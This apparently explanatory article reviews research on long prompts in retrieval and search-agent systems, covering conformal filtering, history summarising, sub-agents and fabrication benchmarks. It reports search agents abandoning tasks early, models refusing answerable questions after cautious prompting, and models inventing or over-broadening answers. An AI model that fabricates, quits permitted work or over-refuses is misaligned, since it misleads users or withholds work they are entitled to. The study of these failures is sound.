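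The order of the passages also mattered. RAG systems usually list the best match first. When Yu and colleagues instead kept 128 passages in their original order, the F1 score rose from 38.4 to 44.4. With only eight passages, the order hardly mattered. Their approach suits a novel or a long report, where later passages depend on earlier ones. Separate complaints have no such order, although sorting them by date might help with questions about what changed.

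### Duplicates and conflicting versions

Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before the passages reach the model, and considers this more important than shortening the prompt. The paper doesn't test this advice, but the damage rival codes did makes it plausible.

Suppose a company's files contain three versions of its refund policy, which allow 14, 30 and 60 days. Because the versions are nearly identical, an embedding search will tend to return all of them. If only the 30-day version is in force, the software can drop the other two. Exact copies of the current version do less harm because they support the same answer, but they take up places that other evidence could fill.

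Software can't always tell which version is right, for example when two witnesses disagree. The user may also need both versions, for example to find out when the policy changed. The developer can then keep both passages and add their dates and sources, so that the model has some basis for choosing or can report the disagreement. The model in Liu's task wasn't given dates or sources.

### Filtering with a statistical guarantee

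Retrieving a fixed number of passages, such as 50, gives too many for a question with two relevant passages and too few for a question with 80. A minimum similarity score lets the number vary by question, but a developer who guesses the minimum can't tell how much evidence it removes. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum with conformal prediction, a statistical method that controls the share of relevant passages it keeps.

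The developer first collects passages that are known to be relevant to some sample questions and gives each a distance from its question, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. With *n* relevant passages and an acceptable loss of α, the cut-off is the distance at position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the distances are sorted from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the software keeps every passage whose distance is no larger than the cut-off.

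With 99 sample passages and an acceptable loss of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest distance. The 99 distances divide the scale into 100 intervals. If a new relevant passage comes from the same kind of material as the sample, its distance is equally likely to fall into any of these intervals. Ninety of them lie below the cut-off, so the software has a 90% chance of keeping the passage.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on NeuCLIR, a collection for research on cross-language search. Keeping the top 30 snippets for each question removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. Conformal filtering met its targets. The table shows the quality of the resulting answers, measured against facts that people had listed as necessary. Without a filter, the score was 0.69.

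| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Embedding distance: score | Text removed | GPT-4o rating: score | Text removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.72 | 22% | 0.71 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 35% | 0.70 | 58% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 53% | 0.68 | 58% |

The improvements are small, but more than half the prompt can be cut with almost no effect on the answers. Having GPT-4o rate every snippet also costs money, so it makes most sense when a more expensive model writes the answer.

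The guarantee holds on average over many passages, so the filter can still remove all the evidence for one question. If an answer needs two passages and the filter independently keeps each with a probability of 90%, it keeps both only about 81% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover passages that the search never found, and it can fail when new questions differ from the sample. In this experiment, a language model decided which snippets counted as relevant, and the researchers checked a tenth of its labels by hand.

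### Reciting the evidence before answering

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no change to the search. The model first reads the long prompt and copies out everything relevant to the question. The software then starts a new prompt with only the copied evidence and the question, and the model answers from that. In the Harwell Mills example, the second prompt would contain the records of the purchase and the loan.

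Reciting the evidence before answering raised the score of a weak model, Mistral 7B, from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems when 26,250 tokens of essays separated the evidence from the question. Part of that gain is unrelated to length, since reciting also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler.

Reciting helped GPT-4o less, raising its scores by 0 to 4 points on two question-answering tests with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The larger gains came on the test with the lower scores, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens.

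The extra step is cheap compared with reading a long prompt. On Fable 5.2, copying out 500 tokens costs 2 cents, and reading them again in a short prompt costs less than one cent. But the model can't use anything it failed to copy. If it finds the loan to Corran Ltd but overlooks the purchase of Harwell Mills, the second prompt contains a bank and a borrower, but nothing that connects them to the question. Du and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when the model can find the evidence accurately, which rules out many of the searches where long prompts cause the most trouble.

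## Why do search agents give up too early?

Search agents often abandon a hard search with most of their turns unused. They either report that they can't find the answer or give one they describe as doubtful. Failed attempts left in the prompt seem to be part of the cause. Telling the agent to continue barely helps. Shortening its history helps more, but the agent can then make two to three times as many tool calls, and many runs then end without any answer.

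### A prompt full of failed searches

In most tests of whether models overlook evidence, researchers write a long prompt and the model reads it once. A search agent produces much of its own prompt, because its queries, results and reasoning stay in the history. If the agent in the Harwell Mills example needed 40 searches to find the buyer, its prompt would by then hold 39 useless queries, hundreds of irrelevant snippets and many notes about what hadn't worked.

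Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such runs end in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. They tested four large open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus and on two benchmarks that require searching the live web, BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch. (For BrowseComp they used a sample of 100 questions.) Each run had at most 100 turns and could end in one of four ways:

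- The agent gives up and says it can't solve the problem.
- It gives an uncertain answer, after noting in its reasoning that some clues remain unconfirmed.
- It gives a confident answer, which may still be wrong.
- It gives no answer, because it runs out of turns or fills its context window.

In one run that ended in an uncertain answer, the agent was asked who governed a state in 2005. The clues were that the state had the lowest population density in its country, shared its state bird with another state, and had a border of over 800 kilometres with a neighbour. The agent answered Frank Murkowski of Alaska, although it had noted that Alaska fits only the first clue, and it suggested that the question might contain errors. It had considered other American states but none outside the United States. The correct answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, who governed Arunachal Pradesh in India.

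The table shows how the BrowseComp runs ended, in per cent:

| Model | Confident, right | Uncertain, right | Confident, wrong | Uncertain, wrong | Gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.8 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 41.8 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.2 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

Xia and colleagues call the last two columns inconclusive failures, which together account for 45% to 58% of the runs. No run reached the turn limit or filled the context window, and GLM-4.7 averaged only 28 tool calls. Inconclusive failures were less common on the other two benchmarks, at 14% to 26% of runs. On xbench-DeepSearch, all four models gave confident wrong answers more often.

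Confident wrong answers came mostly from short runs. As runs got longer, accuracy dropped sharply, and inconclusive failures became the most common outcome well before the context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. This is partly a selection effect, because easy questions end early and the long runs are mostly on hard ones. But Xia and colleagues ran each question five times, and inconclusive failures were common even on questions the model usually got right. In those cases the model could have found the answer but stopped too soon.

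### Do the failed attempts cause the next failure?

Xia and colleagues had another language model mark every step in which the agent made no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of such steps generally ended inconclusively more often. A hard question could cause both the wasted steps and the inconclusive ending, so this doesn't prove that the record of failure harms the agent.

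An experiment with a smaller model provides better evidence of a causal effect. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen3-8B partway through household tasks in a text-based simulator. They inserted one to three failed commands and their error messages into the history, then let the model continue from the same situation with the same number of moves left. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but the failed commands lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more. With three insertions, neutral text alone caused about two-thirds of the loss. A rejected command is different from a search that finds nothing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to search agents.

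The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to keep searching. Xia and colleagues did this up to twice per run, whenever the agent gave up or gave an uncertain answer that was wrong, and left the failed attempts in the prompt. The rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5.

Models may also misjudge how much room they have left. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied "context anxiety", an informal term for abandoning a task because it supposedly needs too many tokens. It tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, using only problems that fitted within the models' limits. Models that expressed this concern overestimated the tokens required by about 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%. The concern accounted for 73% of failures with Claude Sonnet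 3.7 but 11% with the later Sonnet 4.5. Because the models made their estimates after finishing, the results don't show that overestimating made them stop. Training a model on successful solutions that didn't mention the concern reduced the behaviour by more than half.

### Too early or too late?

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite problem, agents that search for too long. They followed six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that the agents usually found evidence early or not at all. In successful runs, the agents stopped soon after finding it. In unsuccessful runs, they continued much longer and gained little. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches per question and got 74.1% right, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, typically made 33 and got 38.0%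 right.

The two findings are compatible. The agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied kept their whole history in the prompt, so their extra searches were much like the ones agents made after Xia and colleagues reminded them to continue. Neither result rules out that searching again from a cleaner prompt could help.

Agents can stop at the wrong time because they pay too little attention to what they have found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models with a source that kept failing. The models knew how many actions they had, and they typically answered on the last one, whether they had eight or 16. With 16, they made about twice as many tool calls but were no more successful.

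Closed models can stop too early as well. In a simulated shop from *CAVEAT* (2026), the best product was buried in 88 pages of results. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hard version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at page 1 and bought an acceptable but inferior product.

### Summarising and trimming the history

If failed attempts in the context make search agents give up too early, the harness can remove them. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of shortening the main agent's context.

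In the summary method, when the history reaches a set length (32,000 tokens for BrowseComp), the harness has the model summarise its progress, deletes the history and continues from the question and the summary. One variant summarises after every ten turns, and another does so when half of the recent steps have made no progress.

Trimming deletes old search results and doesn't require a summary. One version deletes all search results except the last whenever the history gets too long. Another keeps the latest three turns in full and deletes the search results from older turns. A third does the same but adds a summary if the history still grows too long.

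The last method uses sub-agents. The main agent gives a sub-agent a task, such as finding out who bought Harwell Mills. The sub-agent searches with a separate history and returns only a short report, so its failed queries never enter the main agent's prompt.

The first column of figures shows average accuracy over the three benchmarks. The others are for BrowseComp alone. All are percentages except the tool calls:

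| Model and method | Average accuracy | BrowseComp accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, full history | 54.4 | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5, summary | 59.3 | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5, latest three turns | 60.1 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5, latest three plus summary | 62.9 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
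| Qwen3.5, sub-agents | 64.9 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 |
| GLM-4.7, full history | 51.8 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7, summary | 60.4 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 1.4 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.7, latest three turns | 59.9 | 42.0 | 50.3 | 39.0 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7, latest three plus summary | 60.2 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| GLM-4.7, sub-agents | 57.5 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 42.6 |

Every method did better than the full history. Summaries nearly eliminated inconclusive failures on BrowseComp, but most of those runs still didn't produce correct answers. For GLM-4.7, the rate of inconclusive failures fell by 56.8 points, while correct answers rose by 15.2 points and runs with no answer rose by 41.6.

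Summarising more often mainly replaces one kind of failure with another. When Qwen3.5 summarised at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 20.2% to 2.4%, but runs without an answer rose from 16.0% to 38.0%. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs, and the agent made 38% more tool calls.

Trimming reduced inconclusive failures much less than summaries did. Xia and colleagues describe trimming methods as deleting old results but keeping the model's own queries and reasoning. The notes about failed attempts therefore stay in the prompt, which may explain the difference. The trimmed histories may also have been longer than the summarized ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the notes were the cause.

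Some of the unfinished runs might succeed if they were allowed more rounds. According to LLM Reference, a website that collects model data, Meituan's LongCat-2.5 scored 91.9 on BrowseComp in November 2026 with up to 1,024 rounds, a rule for discarding old results and a checking step. But extra rounds bring diminishing returns. In *FALCA* (2026), a study of another search agent on BrowseComp, 89% of the successful runs finished within 120 rounds, and extending the limit to 200 raised this only to 93%.

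### What a shorter history leaves out

A summary can omit a detail that the agent needs later. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which researchers put 2,000 facts about drugs in Claude's context, then compressed them into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long. Asked about 20 of the facts, Claude could still give eight, reported the other 12 as lost, and invented none. Search results are largely useless, so summarizing a search should lose less that matters than this heavy compression of a dense list did.

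Summarising can also drop a user's instructions. Suppose a user asks for the lender to Corran Ltd and adds that the agent must not rely on press reports. A summary may keep the question and drop the condition. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on average only 17% of such conditions survived summarising or trimming, in tests that included long research runs. Keeping the conditions in a separate list and adding it to each new summary raised the share to over 90%.

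Deleting failures from an agent's history can lead it to repeat them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted a failed step and had the agent try again. Of the methods compared, this led to the most repeats of the failed call, and it didn't raise the success rate. In the Harwell Mills search, an agent that forgets Dunmore Textiles' denial may investigate Dunmore again. A one-line note that Dunmore is ruled out would prevent this and add very few tokens to the prompt.

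Keeping only recent turns is even riskier when later steps depend on early discoveries. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that dropping older turns greatly improved performance on a task where each step depended only on recent ones. But in a search, the name Corran, found on turn 3, may be essential on turn 30.

The harness can reduce these losses by archiving what it removes. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave models a command that replaces any part of the history with a summary and stores the original for later. They tested it on 90 questions about US government finances. With prompts limited to 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% with the command and 21% when the harness summarised automatically. The model went back to the archived text after 19% of its summaries.

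Claude Opus 5.5 used the command in only 4% of tasks. When the harness warned it that a 64,000-token limit was near, it usually stopped searching and answered. At small limits, it did worse this way than with automatic summaries. Leading models can therefore still stop early when space is short, although these limits are a small fraction of their normal context windows.

Summarising too soon also lowers scores. Devoto and colleagues normally told the models to wait until the prompt was 85% full before summarising. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarised much earlier, and at limits of 128,000 tokens or more they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries.

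### When sub-agents help

Sub-agents gave Qwen3.5 its best average but were the worst of the seven methods for GLM-4.7, whose inconclusive failures on BrowseComp-Plus rose slightly, from 26.0% to 27.5%. Xia and colleagues conclude that the method suits models that are already good at running a search, since the main agent has to decide what to delegate and when. GLM-5.0 fits this explanation, though three models are too few to establish the rule. On BrowseComp, GLM-5.0 scored 44.6% with the full history, 54.2% with trimming plus summaries and 60.0% with sub-agents.

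The main agent sees only the sub-agent's report. If the sub-agent reports that it found no buyer, the main agent can't tell whether the sub-agent searched with five different verbs or only one. The sub-agent may also leave out a clue that seemed irrelevant to its own task but would have helped with another.

Stronger models also score higher when using several agents. In Anthropic figures collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3 with several agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 as a single agent and 88.5 with several.

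### Several searches in parallel

An agent can also escape a bad history by starting over. Separate runs on the same question often go in different directions, which helps when the main difficulty is finding the right one. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the early stage, before the agent has found a reliable direction.

Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times with the full history. They then removed the runs that ended with the agent giving up or answering uncertainly, and chose among the rest by majority vote, fewest turns or shortest history. If no confident answer remained, they used all the runs. The filter raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and the selection method. With majority voting, Qwen3.5 rose from 64.9% to 69.4%.

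A single run averaged 54.4% and the unfiltered vote reached 64.9%, so most of the improvement came from the vote. A single run with sub-agents also averaged 64.9%, and it took 44 tool calls per question, compared with about 131 for the eight runs. However, the eight runs can work in parallel, so the user may wait less.

The filter relies on uncertain answers usually being wrong, but how often they are wrong varies by benchmark. On BrowseComp, only 6% of Qwen3.5's uncertain answers were right. On BrowseComp-Plus, 66% of Qwen3.5's and 88% of GLM-4.7's were right. Filtering still improved the vote on BrowseComp-Plus, where it also removed many runs that had given up. But a system that runs once and rejects every uncertain answer would discard mostly correct answers on that benchmark.

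### Keeping pages outside the prompt

A harness can also keep long pages out of the history from the start. In *Fetch-then-Explore*, Liu and colleagues give an agent a `fetch` tool that saves a whole web page to a folder and returns only its file name and size. The agent can then use `grep` to search all the saved pages at once, or `read` to view up to 200 lines of one. If it learns on turn 30 that a page from turn 5 matters, it can search that page for the new clue without downloading it again.

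They compared this with four other ways of reading pages, using the same search engine and 200 BrowseComp questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| What the agent can read | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search snippets only | 27.5 | 37.5 | 62.0 |
| An extract from each page it visits | 30.5 | 43.5 | 63.5 |
| A summary of each page it visits | 37.5 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
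| One open page at a time, with a search tool | 42.0 | 50.5 | 66.0 |
| Saved pages in a folder | 44.5 | 52.5 | 70.5 |

The folder scored highest with all three models, but it beat the next-best method by only four to nine questions, and each score is the best of three runs. On WideSearch, where agents fill in tables from many pages, it scored about the same as the best alternative.

Agents with the folder went back to 12% to 20% of their saved pages on BrowseComp, compared with 3% to 10% for agents with the other methods. This supports the idea that a second look helps. Searching the whole folder at once also seemed to matter. When Liu and colleagues limited each `grep` to a single file, Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 44.5% to 39.5%, below its score with one open page at a time. But the model had searched the whole folder on only 15 questions (7.5%), so a loss of ten correct answers is surprisingly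 large. Refused commands and chance may explain some of the drop.

The folder preserves the text of pages, but failed queries, search snippets and the model's reasoning still accumulate in the prompt. Liu and colleagues didn't shorten the history or report how often agents gave up, so the accuracy gains may have little to do with early stopping. A developer could combine the folder with summaries, so that a detail missing from a summary is still in a file, but this helps only if the agent looks there. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) saved the full history to a file before each summary in long programming and research tasks. They told the agents where to find the file, but the agents did no better than with the summary alone.

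## Do longer prompts lead models to invent answers?

A model fabricates when it gives a specific answer to a question that the supplied documents don't answer. All 11 open-weight models given the same kind of test at 32,000 and 200,000 tokens fabricated more often at the longer length. The increases ranged from less than one percentage point to 62, and the choice of model affected the fabrication rate more than the length of the prompt did.

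### Three errors

Suppose someone asks what interest rate Corran Ltd pays on its loan from Northgate Bank.

- The loan record gives a rate of 5%, and the model answers that the documents don't mention one. It has overlooked the evidence.
- The record gives 5%, and the model answers 7%, which is the rate on Corran Shipping's loan. It has attributed a fact to the wrong document.
- No document gives a rate, and the model answers 6%. It has fabricated the answer.

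A user who sees only "7%" or "6%" can't tell which error the model made. The errors can also overlap. If no document gives Corran Ltd's rate and the model answers with Corran Shipping's 7%, the answer counts as fabrication even though the figure is real.

### Documents generated from a database

To measure fabrication, researchers must be certain that the documents don't contain the answer, which is hard to establish for a large collection of real documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids this problem by using software to fill a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then turn the records into documents with templates. Because the database contains every fact in the documents, software can score the answers exactly. No language model writes the documents or grades the answers.

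The method, RIKER, comes from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). The study's documents are leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations.

Two kinds of question test for fabrication. The first is about a person or company that is not in the corpus, with a name from the same list as those that are. The second is about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which the model gives a specific answer. Separate questions test whether the model can find facts that are present.

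Roig tested 35 open-weight models, with eight runs at each of four temperature settings. Roig tested all 35 with prompts of 32,000 tokens, but only 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, because many don't support longer prompts.

### The best rate at each length

The lowest fabrication rate among the models was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths but couldn't take the longest prompt, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest. The roughly ninefold difference is therefore between two different models. Qwen3 Next's own rate rose from 7.04% at 32,000 tokens to 10.25% at 200,000.

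Changes within each model are a fairer measure. The table gives fabrication rates in per cent for GLM 4.5 and the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20 | 16.88 | 27.52 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
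| Qwen3 235B | 19.84 | 22.08 | 33.15 |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed | 23.31 | 21.81 | 32.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.11 | 35.07 | 41.04 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.18 | 43.82 | 47.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44 | 52.22 | 52.09 |

The rate rose by a median of 9.6 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The effect was weaker between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, where the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell for seven, with a median change of 3.8 points. The three largest falls were in small models that answered no more than about 54% of all questions correctly at either length, so they are poor evidence that long prompts can make a model more careful.

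These rates are best cases, since each is the lowest at any temperature, and they apply only to questions without an answer. If 50 of a company's 1,000 questions have no answer in its files, a rate of 10.25% means about five fabricated answers, and GLM 4.6's rate at 200,000 tokens means about 35.

### Different questions, different rates

In Roig's earlier study, Qwen3 Next fabricated less on longer prompts. Its fabrication rate was 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. The first figure is unreliable because only about 11 questions tested for fabrication at that length, so each answer could shift the rate by about nine percentage points.

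Roig then gave ten of the models a larger test, with four sets of 150 fabrication questions. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate was 19.9%. The corpus length is 128,000 tokens in the paper's text but 32,000 in a table. The total token count works out to about 27,500 per question, which fits the shorter length. Qwen3 Next therefore had a rate of about 20% in one study and 7% in the other at the same length. Temperature may explain some of the gap, since the earlier study used a single setting, but the choice of questions probably matters too. Either way, Qwen3 Next's later rise of 3.2 points is too small to show that length made it worse.

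The general pattern has better support. Five of the models in the larger test were also tested at 200,000 tokens in the earlier study, and four of them fabricated more at that length. Fabrication rates rose by 6 to 9 points for three of them and from 9.7% to 78.6% for GLM 4.6, so its collapse appears in both studies.

Neither study separates length from content. The earlier study's longest corpus had 637 documents and its shortest had 110, so the longest also contained more pet deposits and similar names for a model to mix up. The scoring doesn't record whether a model invented a figure or took it from another document.

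### Finding facts and admitting that they are absent

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers when the prompt doesn't contain them. With 32,000-token prompts, GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5% of the questions about a single document and had a fabrication rate of 3.4%. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90.2% but had a fabrication rate of 49.5%. The two models would score almost equally on a benchmark in which every question has an answer.

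Model size was a poor predictor of how often a model fabricated answers. Llama 3.1 405B did so 26.5% of the time, far more often than several smaller models from other families. Roig concludes that whether a model avoids fabrication depends mostly on how developers train it.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, had less effect. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and developers often choose this setting in the hope of more factual answers. Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, and 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them (47%). If temperature made no difference, 0 would be best in only about a quarter of the combinations, so the result if anything favours 0. Roig, however, takes the other 48 combinations, where a higher temperature was best, as evidence against always using 0.

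A better reason to avoid temperature 0 is that models got stuck repeating themselves more often. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at temperature 0 and on 2% at temperature 1.

### Passages that aren't enough

Even a short prompt can make a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 6,000 tokens of retrieved text. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine Ali's country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

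Without any passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1%. With passages, Gemini declined 18.6% and Claude declined 52%. Some of that drop is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But on one of the three datasets, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of questions, and when passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

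Having models decline every question with insufficient context would be too strict, because they still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, from memory or by inference. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to keep. This raised accuracy among the kept answers by 2% to 10%. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

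### Leading commercial models

Several tests from autumn 2026 supply the model with documents. Tests of guessing from memory, such as Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, can't show whether a model notices that a document lacks the answer, because they supply none.

Models can invent answers even when the prompt is short. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, gave 13 models one short report at a time. Doctors had written the questions without seeing the report, so 154 of the 614 questions had no answer in it. The models could mark a question as unanswerable, but they still answered between 11.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 26.0% of those 154. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 15.6% and Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2%.

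Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, tested the effect of adding text. They asked 1,500 questions about test results and medicines that a patient's record didn't mention, and gave each model either the last visit or the whole record. The table shows how often the models answered anyway, in per cent:

| Model | Last visit only | Whole record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
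| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.7 | 29.9 |

Some of these "answers" were long-winded refusals that the scoring software didn't recognise. With more lenient scoring, the whole record still more than doubled the average rate, from 7.0% to 16.2%. Invented values made up about 54% of the genuine errors, so confusion between visits can't explain most of them. Showing only the last visit isn't a practical remedy, because it cut the share of correct answers to questions about test results that were in the record from around 80% to 16% or less.

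Small open models also did worse with a full history. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) asked four of them questions with false premises about patients whose histories averaged 35,000 tokens. On average, the models recognised the false premise 14.8% of the time with the full history and 33.5% with a selection of retrieved facts. One model, Mistral 7B, mostly failed to produce a valid answer from the full history. Excluding Mistral 7B, the averages are about 14% and 24%.

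Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six flagship models as agents searching a folder of financial documents. All 41 questions had answers, so the test measures wrong answers rather than fabrication. Overall accuracy fell for all six models when the folder also held irrelevant files. The share of wrong answers, excluding those a model was forced to give after using up its search budget, rose from 14.8% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This share fell for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but both often used up their budgets, and the answers they then had to give are not counted.

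### Permission to decline

The simplest defence is to tell the model to decline when the documents don't contain the answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tried such an instruction on 100 questions that models should have declined because they had no documents to rely on. Without the instruction, the models declined none. With it, GPT-4o declined all 100 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. A model that declined every question would also get a perfect score on this test, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o could tell when to decline.

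A worked example can make models too cautious. Sinha and McDonald added an unanswerable question to the prompt, about gallbladder stones in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The 13 models then gave 55 fewer false answers in total, with most of the drop coming from one model. But they also withdrew 272 answers to questions that the reports did answer, about 200 of which had been mostly right. That might be acceptable if a false answer could harm a patient, since a doctor who gets no answer can still read the report.

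*Beyond Top-K* reports the same caution in the test on the Gujarat financial report. An agent with embedding search fabricated no answers to the five unanswerable questions, but it also declined eight questions that it could have answered. With a single embedding search, the model answered four of the five unanswerable questions.

Comparing several models worked better. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the 12 other models also answered the question, even if their answers differed. The rate of false answers fell by 4 points, with no detectable loss in overall quality. Running 13 models on every question would be expensive, but less expensive with short documents.

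Telling a model it may decline to answer doesn't help much when the passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which researchers had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Such a passage looks like good evidence, and a model can detect the error only if its training or another source contradicts the passage.

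### Checking quotations

A developer can require the model to quote its evidence and have software search for the quotation in the documents. This takes very little compute and catches invented quotations, but it doesn't establish that a quotation supports the answer. For example, a model might answer that a loan's interest rate is 6% and accurately quote "Northgate Bank granted a loan to Corran Ltd", which doesn't mention a rate.

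Wrong answers can pass such a check because a real passage can have nothing to do with the question. In the radiology test, Sinha and McDonald told the models to answer only with exact words from the report, and the models still answered up to 26% of the unanswerable questions.

Citations have the same weakness. Akinrele and colleagues discarded any citation to a document that wasn't in the prompt, then checked whether the remaining citations pointed to the right hospital stays. Citation precision was 22.0% with the full history and 48.7% with retrieved passages. Most of the gap arose because models given the full history often cited nothing, which was scored as zero. Among answers that included a citation, precision was roughly 49% with the full history and 56% with retrieved passages. Long prompts therefore made the models much less likely to cite a source, but only slightly more likely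 to cite the wrong one.

### A second model that reads the whole document

A verifier is a second model that compares a finished answer with its sources. Fast verifiers typically read only about 8,000 tokens, so they miss most of a long contract. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended one verifier's limit to 32,000 tokens. It reads the documents, the question and the answer, and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported.

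The verifier was tested on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after false statements were inserted into half of the answers. It found 55% of the unsupported content, while a verifier limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%. The limited verifier seems to have accepted most of what it couldn't check, rather than flagging it as unsupported.

The longer verifier processes 24,000 tokens in 63 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a chat service. On short documents, it was slightly less accurate than an existing 8,000-token verifier. On long ones, its recall of 0.55 and F1 of 0.50 imply that only about 46% of what it flagged was unsupported. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore remove more supported content than unsupported content, so it is better to have a person or a stronger model check the flagged passages. That check would still miss the 45% of unsupported content that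 the verifier didn't flag.

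## Do summaries of many documents claim too much?

Summaries of many documents often claim too much. In the largest test, most models from 2023 to 2025 stated scientific findings more broadly than the papers they summarised, and research agents still overstated their evidence in 2026. It is unclear whether longer inputs make this worse, because no study seems to have varied input length and measured over-generalisation.

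Over-generalisation means stating a conclusion more broadly than the source supports. Unlike fabrication, it starts from a real finding, so checking that the finding is in the source won't catch it.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

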